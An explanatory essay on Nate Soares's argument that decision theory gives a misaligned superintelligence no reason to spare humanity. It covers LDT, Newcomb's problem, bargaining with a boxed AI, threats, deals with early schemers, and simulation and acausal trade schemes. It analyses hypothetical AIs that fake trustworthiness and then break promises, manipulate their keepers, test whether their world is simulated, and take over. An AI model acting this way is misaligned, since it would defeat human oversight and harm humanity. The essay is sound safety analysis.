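# Nate Soares's "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things"

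## The hope Soares rejects and the decision theory behind it

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* is an essay Nate Soares published in October 2022 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on those risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a few of the paragraphs. The essay is about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose makers failed to give it the goals they intended. Soares uses the field's standard example, the paperclip maximiser. The paperclips stand for any goal that is unrelated to human welfare and that an AI can always achieve more fully with more matter and energy.

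Such an AI would seem to have every reason to use up the Earth and whatever else it can reach. Some people who accept this still expect the AI to leave humanity something. Soares cites a tweet by Will Eden suggesting that a paperclip maximiser might leave humans a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. The idea relies on logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions of it. LDT agents can cooperate with each other in situations where more traditional agents cannot. The argument is that a superintelligence would presumably reason well and so use LDT, and would then cooperate with humans too, giving up a few stars out of a great many. Soares thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of why LDT agents cooperate.

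A similar hope appeared in 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum on superintelligence, that people might deter a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its observations were real or simulated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed a similar effect, which he called "anthropic capture", in which an AI behaves well because it may be in a simulation. The hope came up again after the essay was published, when Noosphere89 (2022) linked to it in *Logical Decision Theories* on 25 October and asked whether these theories might be humanity's final failsafe.

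### Newcomb's problem and Omicron's boxes

Much of the case for LDT rests on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

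An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) weighs only what her act physically causes. She reasons that the million is either there or not, that she can't change this now, and that taking both boxes makes her $1,000 richer in either case. The predictor usually foresees this reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets only $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend functional decision theory (FDT), their current formulation of LDT. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that also runs in the predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if 6288 + 1048 came to a different number, both displays would change. The FDT agent therefore expects the opaque box to be 99% likely to be full if she takes it alone and 1% likely if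 she takes both boxes. She takes only the opaque box, because that is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

The predictor does not have to be nearly that good. Let p be the chance that she is right, whichever way the agent chooses. Taking one box then pays p × 1,000,000 on average, and taking both pays (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The first sum is larger when 2p × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005. Soares gives this figure, 50.05%, for an agent who values each dollar equally. It is only slightly better than chance. At this threshold, the opaque box is full 50.05% of the time for people who take one box and 49.95% of the time for people who take both. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point, on a million dollars, is worth exactly the $1,000 that people give up by taking one box. If the predictor would fill the box just as often for either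 kind of person, Soares advises taking both.

He makes the point with a parable. Omicron, the little sister of Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another. She tells an LDT agent that it may take either or both, and that she has already chosen whether to fill the first. The agent takes both, which astonishes a watching CDT agent who thought LDT agents take one box. But Omicron filled the box without regard to what the agent would do, so leaving the $1,000 behind would gain the agent nothing. LDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem because they get more money that way, and in this case they get more by taking both.

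### The prisoner's dilemma and the rock

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate and will not meet again each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 each. Two LDT agents who know they reason alike also know they will choose alike. Their choice is therefore between getting 2 each and getting 1 each, and they cooperate. Soares expects a paperclip maximiser to cooperate with another LDT agent in this way because it gets more paperclips by doing so, not out of fellow feeling.

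If the same LDT agent plays against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

The hope of a few stars depends on which of these opponents humanity resembles. People who build a paperclip maximiser by accident, or in a hurry because a competitor is close behind, would have built it whether or not it was going to spare them. From the AI's side they are a cooperate-rock. (Humans who kept the AI locked up until they could tell whether it would repay them would be in a different position, if they could manage it.)

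Soares does allow for a world in which LDT agents spare rocks. For example, say 10% of an agent's possible opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with rocks. An agent that spares rocks and cooperates with everyone else gets 2 from every opponent. An agent that exploits rocks gets 3 from each rock, but the other opponents defect against it, so it does best to defect against them too and gets 1 from each. It averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by sparing rocks. If rocks are a share r of the population, the exploiter averages 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, which exceeds 2 when rocks make up more than half of the population.

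One commenter on the essay noted a further condition, that the 90% must be able to find out how a player would treat a rock. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, players have no access to an opponent's decision procedure.

Soares also weights opponents by wealth, meaning how many paperclips the AI stands to gain from dealing with each. This can reverse the result. If one opponent in ten is still a rock, but the game with it has ten times the stakes of each of the other nine, then sparing the rock earns 2 × 10 + 2 × 9 = 38 over the ten games and exploiting it earns 3 × 10 + 1 × 9 = 39. Soares thinks the real case looks like this. A humanity that builds the AI regardless is handing over all of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could reach, and he doubts that all the agents who might object to humanity's treatment together have as much to offer.

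### The same cases in the formal theory

Soares sends readers who want to check all this to section 5 of the 2017 paper, as far as its fourth equation, which defines the choice of an FDT agent:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution over how the world might be, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it according to G, and leaves the rest unchanged. The equation for CDT has almost the same form, but a CDT agent sets the variable for its own physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for its decision function's output given x. Other agents' predictions may also depend on that output.

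Omicron's boxes and the lone rock are easy cases for this equation because nothing in the graph connects the function's output to the contents of the box or to the rock's move. Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT and CDT give the same advice whenever the agent's act correlates with other things only because it causes them. So in the situations that Soares thinks resemble humanity's, an LDT agent does what a CDT agent would do.

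In the mixed population, a CDT agent that sees a rock in front of it updates on the sight, drops the other 90% from consideration and defects. An FDT agent uses the sight of the rock only to determine which output to set, and still gives weight to the opponents who would have cared about that output. (By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.) But the equation sets one output at a time. An agent that defects against everybody averages 1.2. If it changes only its answer to rocks, the other 90% still find it defecting against them, and its average falls to 1.1. It has to change both answers together to reach 2. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and that this makes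 a difference in certain dilemmas with several agents. The exception about rocks appears to be one of those dilemmas, so it needs the footnote's version of the theory as well as the equation.

A larger gap is that the equation works only for an agent that already has the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for working out what depends on a decision function's output. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Soares reserves the name LDT for whatever finished theory would solve it. One commenter inferred that well-designed agents might differ on what depends on their choices. One agent might see its choice reflected in anything that reasons even remotely as it does, while another might see it only in near-perfect copies of itself. An AI of the first sort might treat the human decision to build it as depending on its own later conduct. The commenter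 did not find this encouraging, because people could not steer that kind of dependence towards outcomes they like.

### Wei Dai's complaint

Yudkowsky may be partly to blame if the hope rests on a misreading. Wei Dai, whose 2009 writing Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, made this charge in the comments. The charge goes back to a dispute some fifteen years earlier over "Smart Losers", Dai's article about the evolution of intelligence. In it, clever players defect in the rounds of a game that they can work out nobody else will observe. Duller players learn to distrust them, so a reputation for cleverness harms the players who have it. Yudkowsky wanted Dai to retract the article. He argued that clever players of the LDT kind would realise that duller players were predicting them and would make cooperation the clever thing to do. Dai answered that dull players often cannot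 simulate clever ones at all, in which case the two players' choices are logically independent and the clever player should defect.

Dai pointed out that if Yudkowsky was right that a human can cooperate with an LDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then humanity, if it failed to solve alignment, could "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence and count on good treatment in return. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to each other. He said he would have described them as coordinating well with each other, "and not so with us". He explained that by a dumb player he had meant one who could not compute the pseudorandom numbers behind the hidden rounds but could otherwise simulate opponents faithfully. He had not realised that the discussion was about humans, and he apologised for the confusion. Dai replied that the article mentioned humans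 in its first paragraph and that Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai personally.

Dai seems to be right about the history. Yudkowsky had told Dai that he was running a small simulation of the clever player in his own head, which makes a human the kind of player whose predictions count. But in the same comment Yudkowsky also stated the condition that Soares's essay depends on. He wrote that a person who fails to compute correctly what an LDT agent does will suffer for it, because that person's action then does not depend on the agent's output. Dai does not dispute the condition, but he thinks Yudkowsky was too optimistic about how often humans could meet it. He ended by calling the whole matter a historical footnote.

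### Agents that forget what they value

Another hope in the comments starts from updatelessness, which means that an FDT agent acts on the policy it would have wanted before it saw anything. One commenter suggested that a fully worked-out theory might have the agent choose its policy as if it did not yet know which agent it was. Since it might turn out to be a paperclip maximiser or a human being, it would want whichever of them came to power to leave something for the other. The commenter added that the idea might be crazy. Another commenter thought that an AI of this sort could still do nice things for humans with a small fraction of the universe.

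It is unclear why an AI would come to reason like this. An agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor gets more of what it values by being disposed to take one box, as ordinary updatelessness recommends, but an AI that already knows it values paperclips gets no extra paperclips by setting that knowledge aside. A critic in the thread raised this objection and added that, without that knowledge, the agent's guess about what it will turn out to value may not match the values that agents really have. The critic also argued that if the AI hopes distant agents will make the same choice, it could cooperate with them directly without forgetting anything. The first commenter conceded that the route was unlikely, and had meant only that it was the most plausible way for an updateless theory to benefit humans.

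A third participant pointed out that although FDT treats a choice as an impersonal fact about a function that anyone might be running, V in the equation is still the agent's own measure of value. This commenter liked the idea of a compassionate variant but saw no reason an AI would need one to overpower humanity. The hope would then be that people work out such a theory and deliberately build AIs that follow it.

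### Whether a misaligned AI would use LDT

Soares and the people he is answering both assume that a superintelligence would be an LDT agent, but it is disputed whether LDT is the right theory of rational choice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, written by a referee of the 2017 paper, holds that with two transparent boxes it is rational to take both, which guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. An AI might still use a theory that philosophers reject if the process that produced it favoured agents of that kind. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that it would.

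The usual argument is that LDT agents get richer, and DiGiovanni quotes an example. Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and the other is the reverse. They cannot make side payments. LDT agents will accept whichever trade comes up, and both do very well on average. DiGiovanni replies that CDT agents can do as well by committing in advance. If Bob has made no such commitment, somebody still has to show that his decision and Alice's are linked closely enough for each to count on the other. Some training methods may even push systems away from LDT. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how much reward to expect from each act. Under certain assumptions, such a system can only settle on policies that take both of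 Newcomb's boxes.

A commenter called interstice objected that a CDT agent who commits to acting like an LDT agent has in effect become one, so there is pressure towards LDT after all. Interstice and DiGiovanni argued over a case called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks for $100, and on heads she pays $10,000, but only to people who would have paid the $100 on tails. Anyone who hears of this before the toss should commit to paying, since the commitment is worth $4,950 on average. DiGiovanni had in mind an agent who learns of the game only after the coin has come up tails. Paying then loses $100 and gains nothing, so selection for resources would work against agents who pay.

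This leaves room for an AI that is neither purely CDT nor purely LDT. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. Such an AI would be no kinder to the people who made it. By the time it decides what to do with the Earth, they have already switched it on. A CDT agent regards that as a past event it cannot change, and an LDT agent regards it as an event that never depended on its choice, so neither has a reason to reward them for it. Whether the AI uses LDT matters more in Soares's reply to people who would threaten it, because that reply relies on LDT agents refusing to give in.

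## Why humans could not strike a bargain with the AI or threaten it

Soares also considers a person in a stronger position than a cooperate-rock. She has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box, where it cannot make paperclips, and she offers to let it out in return for half of the reachable universe. The AI would seem to have good reason to agree, since half is better than nothing.

To get this far, Soares has to grant two things he does not believe. One is that the AI cannot manipulate her. He expects that a real superintelligence "hacks through you like butter". A commenter replied that people who only read source code, written by other people, are safe from manipulation, at least of a direct kind. But Soares has in mind an AI made of numbers that came out of a training process and that nobody fully understands. He also grants that the choice is really hers. In practice he expects a bureaucracy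 to hold the key and to release the AI because the competition is close behind. (Half is only his stand-in for whatever a fair division would be.)

### When the AI would keep its word

A person who lets the AI out in exchange for a promise needs it to keep that promise long afterwards. Soares imagines the AI deciding whether to do so once it has finished spreading through space and is about to start making paperclips. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) may keep its side of a deal even after it has received the benefit, but only if the person would have chosen differently had it been going to break its promise. Soares thinks she was just guessing, so LDT gives the AI no reason to keep its promise.

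He does not put this as a formula, but a simple reconstruction is possible. Let h be the chance that she releases the AI if it would keep its word, and b the chance that she releases it if it would not. She asks for a share s of the universe. If the AI values all matter equally and gets nothing while it is locked up, keeping its word is worth h(1 − s) to it and breaking its word is worth b. It therefore pays only if

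h(1 − s) > b

If the AI promises humans half the universe, it does better by keeping its word only if h, the chance that the human releases a faithful AI, is more than twice b, the chance that she releases a treacherous one. Suppose she is a fairly good judge, with h at 90% and b at 50%. The AI still does better by cheating, which gets it 0.5 of the universe on average, compared with 0.45 for keeping its word. If she is equally good at recognising faithful and treacherous AIs, she has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Newcomb's predictor has to be right only just over 50.05% of the time, because the agent in that problem gives up a thousandth of the prize rather than half.

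Suppose she looks through the code, doesn't fully understand it, and decides that it looks like the code of an LDT agent. She estimates a 50% chance that the AI will keep its promise. She would then get a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than she expects from the next AI someone builds, so she lets it out. Soares thinks this reasoning is fatal because she would release every AI that looks like this one, whether or not it would keep its promise. That makes h and b equal, so the AI gets twice as much by cheating, and her way of deciding had already settled whether it would keep the promise when she made her 50% estimate.

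Soares agrees that a clever AI that stands to gain from a trade has a strong incentive to find a way to prove its honesty, but he thinks it has a stronger one to seem honest and then cheat. In the formula, raising h to certainty is worth half the universe to the AI, and raising b to certainty is worth all of it. A mind that the inspector only partly understands can look trustworthy without being so. She could refuse to open the box, but then Soares expects the next misaligned AI to kill her.

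Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes a related problem from the literature on war. A side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to honour the present terms later. A boxed superintelligence is an extreme case, since the person loses all her power over it when she lets it out.

### Asking for a single star system

The condition can also be written as (h − b)/h > s. A star system is roughly 10^-24 of the resources in the reachable universe, so if humans ask for only that much, the condition holds as long as treachery would lower the AI's chance of release by slightly more than one part in 10^24. It seems odd that an AI could rule out such a slight dependence.

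Soares thinks a superintelligence could probably tell that a person had never looked at the part of its code that mattered, even if it had to drive the probability that she had looked down to 10^-24. That takes as much evidence as about 80 independent tosses of a fair coin (he says "75ish"). The AI could use the resources of a whole star to study how humans think, and it might have scans of the person's brain.

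Soares argues that a paperclip maximiser would care whether the person inspecting it could tell, from its particular code, if it would keep its side of a bargain, and whether she acted on what she found. He accepts that people who inspect an AI must be at least slightly more likely to release a good one than a bad one, but says this is the wrong comparison because the maximiser already has the code it has. He also accepts that a human might manage to make that judgement and act on it with a probability well above 10^-24. But success would leave traces, and the AI could probably observe a failure.

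He offers this as a guess, and it is much less secure than his case about half the universe. Eighty independent tosses are hard to get if one doubt affects all the evidence at once. For instance, the AI might be slightly unsure of its own theory of what depends on its choices, and further brain scans would not settle that. Such a doubt helps humans only if, on balance, it favors keeping the bargain, since the AI could also imagine that its treachery somehow made release more likely. But people are at least trying to release AIs that would keep their word, and that may be enough to tip the balance when the AI would give up so little.

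The AI may give up even less by leaving humans a star system if it doesn't value every star equally. An AI that mainly wants to protect its own reward signal might get very little from the last star system, and the condition depends on the fraction of its total value that it would give up. Soares agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy and an asteroid easier than a star, but he still guesses that humans get nothing.

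### Rival bidders

Even a perfect inspector has to find out how much of the universe the AI would really hand over, and turn down poor offers. If she would release it in exchange for any share, it has no reason to offer more than a token one. Soares also notes that if other teams are close behind with similar AIs, the next AI can underbid her.

One commenter gave the example of a person who will let AI A, which wants paperclips, out of its box only in exchange for half the universe. Another team will soon carelessly release AI B, which wants staples. A and B cannot talk, but each can predict what the other would do, which makes an acausal trade possible. A stays in its box so that B comes to power, and B makes three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both do better than if A had accepted the person's offer, which would have left A with half and B with nothing.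 Whatever share the person asks for, B can ask for less. A might not even need a deal if the next AI is likely to want the same things, because waiting would then serve its goal almost as well.

So an AI in a box may be able to gain something even if nobody lets it out. If it can secure a share r of the universe that way, even a person who reads its mind perfectly can ask for no more than 1 − r in exchange for releasing it. The same commenter noticed that she can still get something, because an AI released six months later starts its expansion half a light-year behind, never reaches quite as much, and cannot bid with resources it will never have. The commenter guessed that the difference might be worth "a solid galaxy or ten" for a very long time, and found no further obstacle to a bargain of that size, apart from the enormous ones that Soares had assumed away. This argument seems right,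 so underbidding limits how much a perfect inspector can get but doesn't reduce her share to zero.

### Saying what one wants

She also has to tell the AI what to do with her half. Soares imagines, for simplicity, that humans only want diamonds. Even defining a diamond as "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" is too vague for a mind that does not think in anything like English. If the AI guesses what she means, it may build something almost worthless to her. Real human values are much harder to define than diamonds. She could ask the AI to make her more intelligent and consult her later, but then she would have to define an increase in intelligence that preserves her values.

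Several commenters found this unconvincing. One said that the AI could promise to learn human concepts later, and that deep learning has shown that AIs can pick up common sense. This commenter had thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. Another pointed out that a superintelligence would probably know what people meant better than they do. A third would leave the translation to the AI, which wants to get out and so has a strong incentive to teach the human whatever she needs to know to agree.

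These replies deal with the diamond story fairly well, but Soares has a second point, which the first commenter came to on reading further. The person has to confirm that the AI's commitment contains exactly the right concept and binds its whole mind. An AI may understand what she wants and still be committed to something else, such as piles of paperclips in a vaguely human shape. Soares gives the example of an AI that learned "good" from examples that humans had labelled. People will have labelled some bad things as good because they look good, so the AI may conclude that the word covers whatever people would label that way. A promise to do "good" in this sense is of little use to her even if the AI keeps it, so she still has to tell a promise worth having from one that only looks like it.

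### Devils and angels

Soares concludes that anyone able to make such a bargain would not need it. They would have to understand an alien mind well enough to predict its choices in the distant future and to find in it a correct idea of what humans want. He suspects that someone who understood a mind this well could solve most of the alignment problem and build an AI that gave people good things unconditionally.

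A commenter objected that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a person might be able to recognise well-aligned code that she could never have written.

Soares has a partial answer, because one of his own examples relies on this gap. He imagines keeping the paperclip maximiser switched off unless it writes the code of a new AI that would verifiably spend 99.9% of the universe on what humanity would want on reflection and 0.1% on paperclips. If it refuses, people store it and try a different one. They can't write the new AI themselves, but they can check it, so they don't have to trust a promise or predict what the paperclip maximiser will do later. The objection counts against the claim that people who can check minds this well could build an aligned AI themselves, but not against the weaker claim that they have better uses for the skill than bargaining over promises.

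Another commenter doubted that the AI would settle for 0.1%. Every possible AI could reason that it does better if all of them refuse low offers. For an AI with a 1% chance of being the one created, accepting 0.1% is worth 0.001% of the universe on average. If all the possible AIs demand half and the humans give in, that average rises to 0.5%, which is 500 times as much. To avoid giving in, the humans would have to be willing to store one AI after another and get nothing, which is harder if a rival laboratory might release its own AI in the meantime.

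### Threats

If the AI won't accept a bargain, people might try to threaten it. In the version Soares discusses, they resolve that if they survive by luck, they will run many copies of the AI and give those copies low rewards unless the AI has handed over half the universe. This could only work on an AI that cares more about its own rewards than about paperclips, and Soares thinks it would be hard to make one that does. But his main reply is that LDT agents do not give in to threats. He uses "threat" to mean a commitment to harm someone, to one's own disadvantage, in order to change what they do.

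Others have a reason to threaten an agent only if it sometimes gives in, because carrying out a threat against an agent that always refuses takes resources and achieves nothing. By Soares's figures, an AI that gives in ends up with many copies and an average reward of 0.5, while an AI that refuses very probably exists only once and gets a reward of 1.

Soares thinks a threat will fail if people make it only because it might work and is easy to try. If they would punish the AI only because punishment might influence it, then an AI that is sure to refuse gives them no reason to punish it. To influence an LDT agent, they would have to correctly predict that it will refuse, and then spend resources on punishing it anyway. Punishing the AI whatever it does wouldn't help either, because it would suffer the same harm whether or not it yielded, so it may as well keep the universe.

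A harder case is someone who would punish a refusal even while knowing that the threat was useless. Suppose that the AI would lose 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished. If this person is the only one it will ever meet, it should yield. But if yielding also attracts twenty imitators who would have left a stubborn agent alone, its total loss from yielding rises to 21. Soares expects imitators, because other agents could damage their own minds until they no longer noticed that their threats were futile, and then hide what they had done. He allows that an LDT agent might give in if nobody else it could plausibly meet would be tempted to do this. The refusal therefore depends on which other agents the AI might meet, as the treatment of cooperate-rocks does, and he calls his view of that a "pretty-strong guess".

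An AI that refuses to give in to threats may still suffer if someone is reckless enough to carry one out, but that alone does not make refusing a mistake. DiGiovanni observes that an uncertain agent's best strategy can lead to conflict, even though conflict always looks wasteful afterwards.

One commenter thought that the rule against yielding might not apply here, because the AI is implicitly threatening humans too, and added that it is difficult to define a threat. By Soares's definition, the AI isn't threatening anyone, because it would use up the Earth to make paperclips however people responded. The difficulty of defining a threat is a more serious problem, because it also affects the boxed AI. Mohseni distinguishes between what a party would have had if the two sides had never met and what it gets if they fail to agree. One could call a demand a threat if it makes the second worse than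 the first. By that test, the person with the key is making an offer, because an AI that had never met humans would not exist, so keeping it in a box takes nothing from it. But if the AI compares its position with what careless humans would have done, letting it out without asking for anything in return, then refusing to release it looks like a punishment. It might then treat the whole bargain as a threat and ignore it.

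Threats would probably fail even against an AI that took them seriously. In Mohseni's model, the harm each side can do affects the terms they reach. But suppose an AI no longer needs people and does not care about them. It will then accept terms that leave people better off than before AI only if the fraction of its potential output they can destroy exceeds the share of resources they need to be as well off as they were. The damage people can do is limited, and it becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as the AI becomes more capable.

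### Offers to weaker AIs

Some researchers have recently proposed paying AIs that are too weak to take over. In June 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, paying such an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, to stop sabotaging safety research or to help guard against its successors. They agree with Soares that a powerful AI that always wants more would ignore the offer and try to take over. Their proposal is for AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and will soon be replaced by successors that may not share their goals. Such an AI has little to gain by betrayal, so people don't need to foresee its distant choices. People can pay at once for help that they can check, and keep the rest of the payment in escrow until better tools show whether the AI kept its side.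 The AI also has to believe that people will pay, which is difficult because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, humans have so much control over what it sees and remembers. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, warns that a laboratory could fake the contract, and suggests escrow and smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. Stastny and colleagues would give the money to a foundation whose trustees act for the AI, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on the laboratory's word. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours quick payments that people cannot take back, which avoid the need for long promises. Even then, a deal requires an AI that behaves better because of the offer and responds to whether people are keeping their side.

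## Whether simulations or other civilisations could pay for our survival

If the people facing the AI have nothing it wants, someone else might offer it something to spare them. Those same people could do so later if they survived, but they would have to take the reward from what the AI had left them. Suppose they promise that if the AI leaves them half the reachable universe, they will use that half to run many copies of the AI in simulations of its past, and will reward the copies that are kind. The AI cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, so kindness seems to be the best way to get paperclips. In Soares's example, the humans give 1% of the universe as a reward, so the AI ends up with 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of the universe. If it takes everything, the humans never run the copies and it gets the whole universe. Even if the humans returned their entire half, the AI would get no more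 than it would by taking everything.

The AI might also suspect that someone outside our universe is simulating it. Soares thinks this is true to a small degree, but he sees no reason for the simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for making corkscrews in addition to paperclips.

Another idea is to train the AI in increasingly complex simulations, so that it never knows when it has reached base reality. Soares expects it to know, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run and is the first world that convincingly explains how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make superintelligent trades on the stock market and watch the reaction, which may be very hard to fake without simulating a great many human brains.

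Soares takes the possibility of aliens paying more seriously. The AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case it later meets a civilisation that will pay for them. Friendly aliens might buy them and give the scanned people a small place to live. But humans would have no part in this trade, having lost their universe, and would depend on "the competence and compassion of aliens". Buyers in other universes would also have to predict the AI from afar and convince it that they had paid. Soares thinks they could do more good in universes that already have an aligned AI, where a flourishing civilisation costs less.

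### Branches where alignment succeeds

In a comment on the essay, interstice suggested that humans who survive in other quantum branches would be better placed to make a trade. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, different histories exist side by side as branches, each with a weight that works like a probability. If alignment is possible at all, humanity presumably succeeds at it in some branches. The survivors there could turn some of their matter into paperclips on condition that the AIs in other branches spare their humans. The trade would have to be acausal, since nobody can send messages between branches. Unlike the humans in the 0.51 example, the survivors would be offering resources that the AI could not otherwise get.

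Soares doubted that the branches where humanity survives would have enough resources to buy our survival in the others. Giving humanity a 20% chance may only reflect ignorance about an outcome that is already almost fixed, so it doesn't imply that 20% of branches succeed. Similarly, he gave better than one-in-a-billion odds that something can break the light-speed limit, but didn't conclude that one photon in a billion does so. If success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches have a weight of about 2^-75 relative to the others. Soares thought that the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for humanity in the other branches, even with all the matter they had.

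He also thought that the survivors would not know whom to pay. Perhaps humanity survives in 1% of branches, while 1% fill up with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on for many other outcomes. The survivors might also have better uses for their resources, such as buying the stored minds of dead aliens from aliens they meet in their own universe. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so trading part of one universe for part of another would be a bad deal even without transaction costs.

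Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, called this last guess "astronomically wrong" as a description of her own values. She thinks a tiny fraction of the reachable universe would nearly satisfy them, and that two rooms of a trillion people are virtually as good as one room of two trillion. She would take a certain utopia of 100 million people, including herself and those she loves, over a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Another commenter objected that she was confusing the pleasure of other people's company with the value of their existence. Kosoy replied that even someone impartial between people can value each additional person less. Soares said he was quite uncertain whether humanity's considered values have diminishing returns on a cosmic scale. The trade requires only that some survivors with resources of their own share Kosoy's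 values on this point.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi (2024) turned the idea into a detailed plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Humanity's successful descendants would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch what a misaligned AI does when it takes over one of them. They would give the AI 10 real planets if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans unharmed and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. Otherwise it would get, at best, a server to run on. The AI must meet these conditions before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real, so the tests that Soares lists would come too late.

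Matolcsi would give less to an AI that killed people during its takeover, and only 2 planets to one that kept everybody as minds in a virtual world. The AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, so nobody has to define human values for it.

Take an AI that values every real planet equally and simulated ones not at all. By sparing Earth it loses 1 planet if it is in base reality and gains 10 if it is in a simulation. If q is its chance of being in a simulation, it should spare Earth when

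10q > 1 − q

or when q is more than 1/11, about 9%.

It may seem that the descendants could push q as high as they liked by running more simulations. Soares answered that the number of simulations does no work if the AI cares about the world outside them, and a short calculation bears this out. Let w be the total weight of the branches that succeed and 1 − w the weight of those that fail. If each successful branch runs n simulations and pays k planets in each, then q = wn/(wn + 1 − w), and the condition kq > 1 − q becomes

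wnk > 1 − w

Only the total number of planets paid, nk, matters. Ten planets in each of a million simulations have the same effect as ten million planets in one. If w is 2^-75, the total has to exceed about 4 × 10^22 planets. That is an enormous number, but if a star system is 10^-24 of the reachable universe, as Soares assumes, it is only one planet from every 26 or so systems. So by his figures, the survivors could still buy a planet, and even a few stars.

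Matolcsi agreed that an ideal maximiser would look only at the total. He wants many simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might use CDT and respond to probably being in a simulation, even if it would ignore an acausal trade. But others could also make offers to such an AI. One commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own early days, with rewards for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks humans could outbid it for Earth, since they want the planet far more than anyone else does. He was less confident about a bolder version for AIs that care only about their own survival. In this version, the descendants would guarantee survival to an AI that handed power to an aligned successor. He conceded that this would probably fail, because others could make rival offers to such an AI.

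The plan also depends on people keeping their word once they are safe. Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can bind their future self, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a child who vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of a later fortune on them would probably keep the vow. Buck Shlegeris advised against a firm commitment because acausal trade might expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi ended with a milder promise to advocate the scheme, and to put a significant share of his own resources into it if necessary, unless a serious new objection turned up.

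### How thin the surviving branches are

Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought 2^-75 was far too low. Greenblatt argued that if Soares is about 35, a single bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have decided whether someone as useful was born. If Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10^10, a modest estimate for someone who thinks the work is worth doing, then one bit can change the chance by that much, and 75 bits should change it by much more than 2^-75. Only ten years ago, about ten bits might have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work, which on the same assumptions would lower the chance by one in 10^13.

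Soares answered that 2^-75 was the point at which the survivors can no longer buy a star, not his estimate of the weight. He agreed that 75 well-chosen bits would very likely be enough to save a doomed Earth if they acted 50 years ago, when they could change who was born. He guessed that changes made today would take more than 75, but he was not sure. He added that branches that split off earlier contain more survivors, but those survivors have less reason to think of us as themselves and many more lost populations to consider.

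These concessions weaken his first objection a good deal. The objection is strongest once the AI is already taking over, because hardly any branches that split off then will survive. But payment could come from branches that split off decades earlier, if the people in them care enough about us.

### The gas in the chamber

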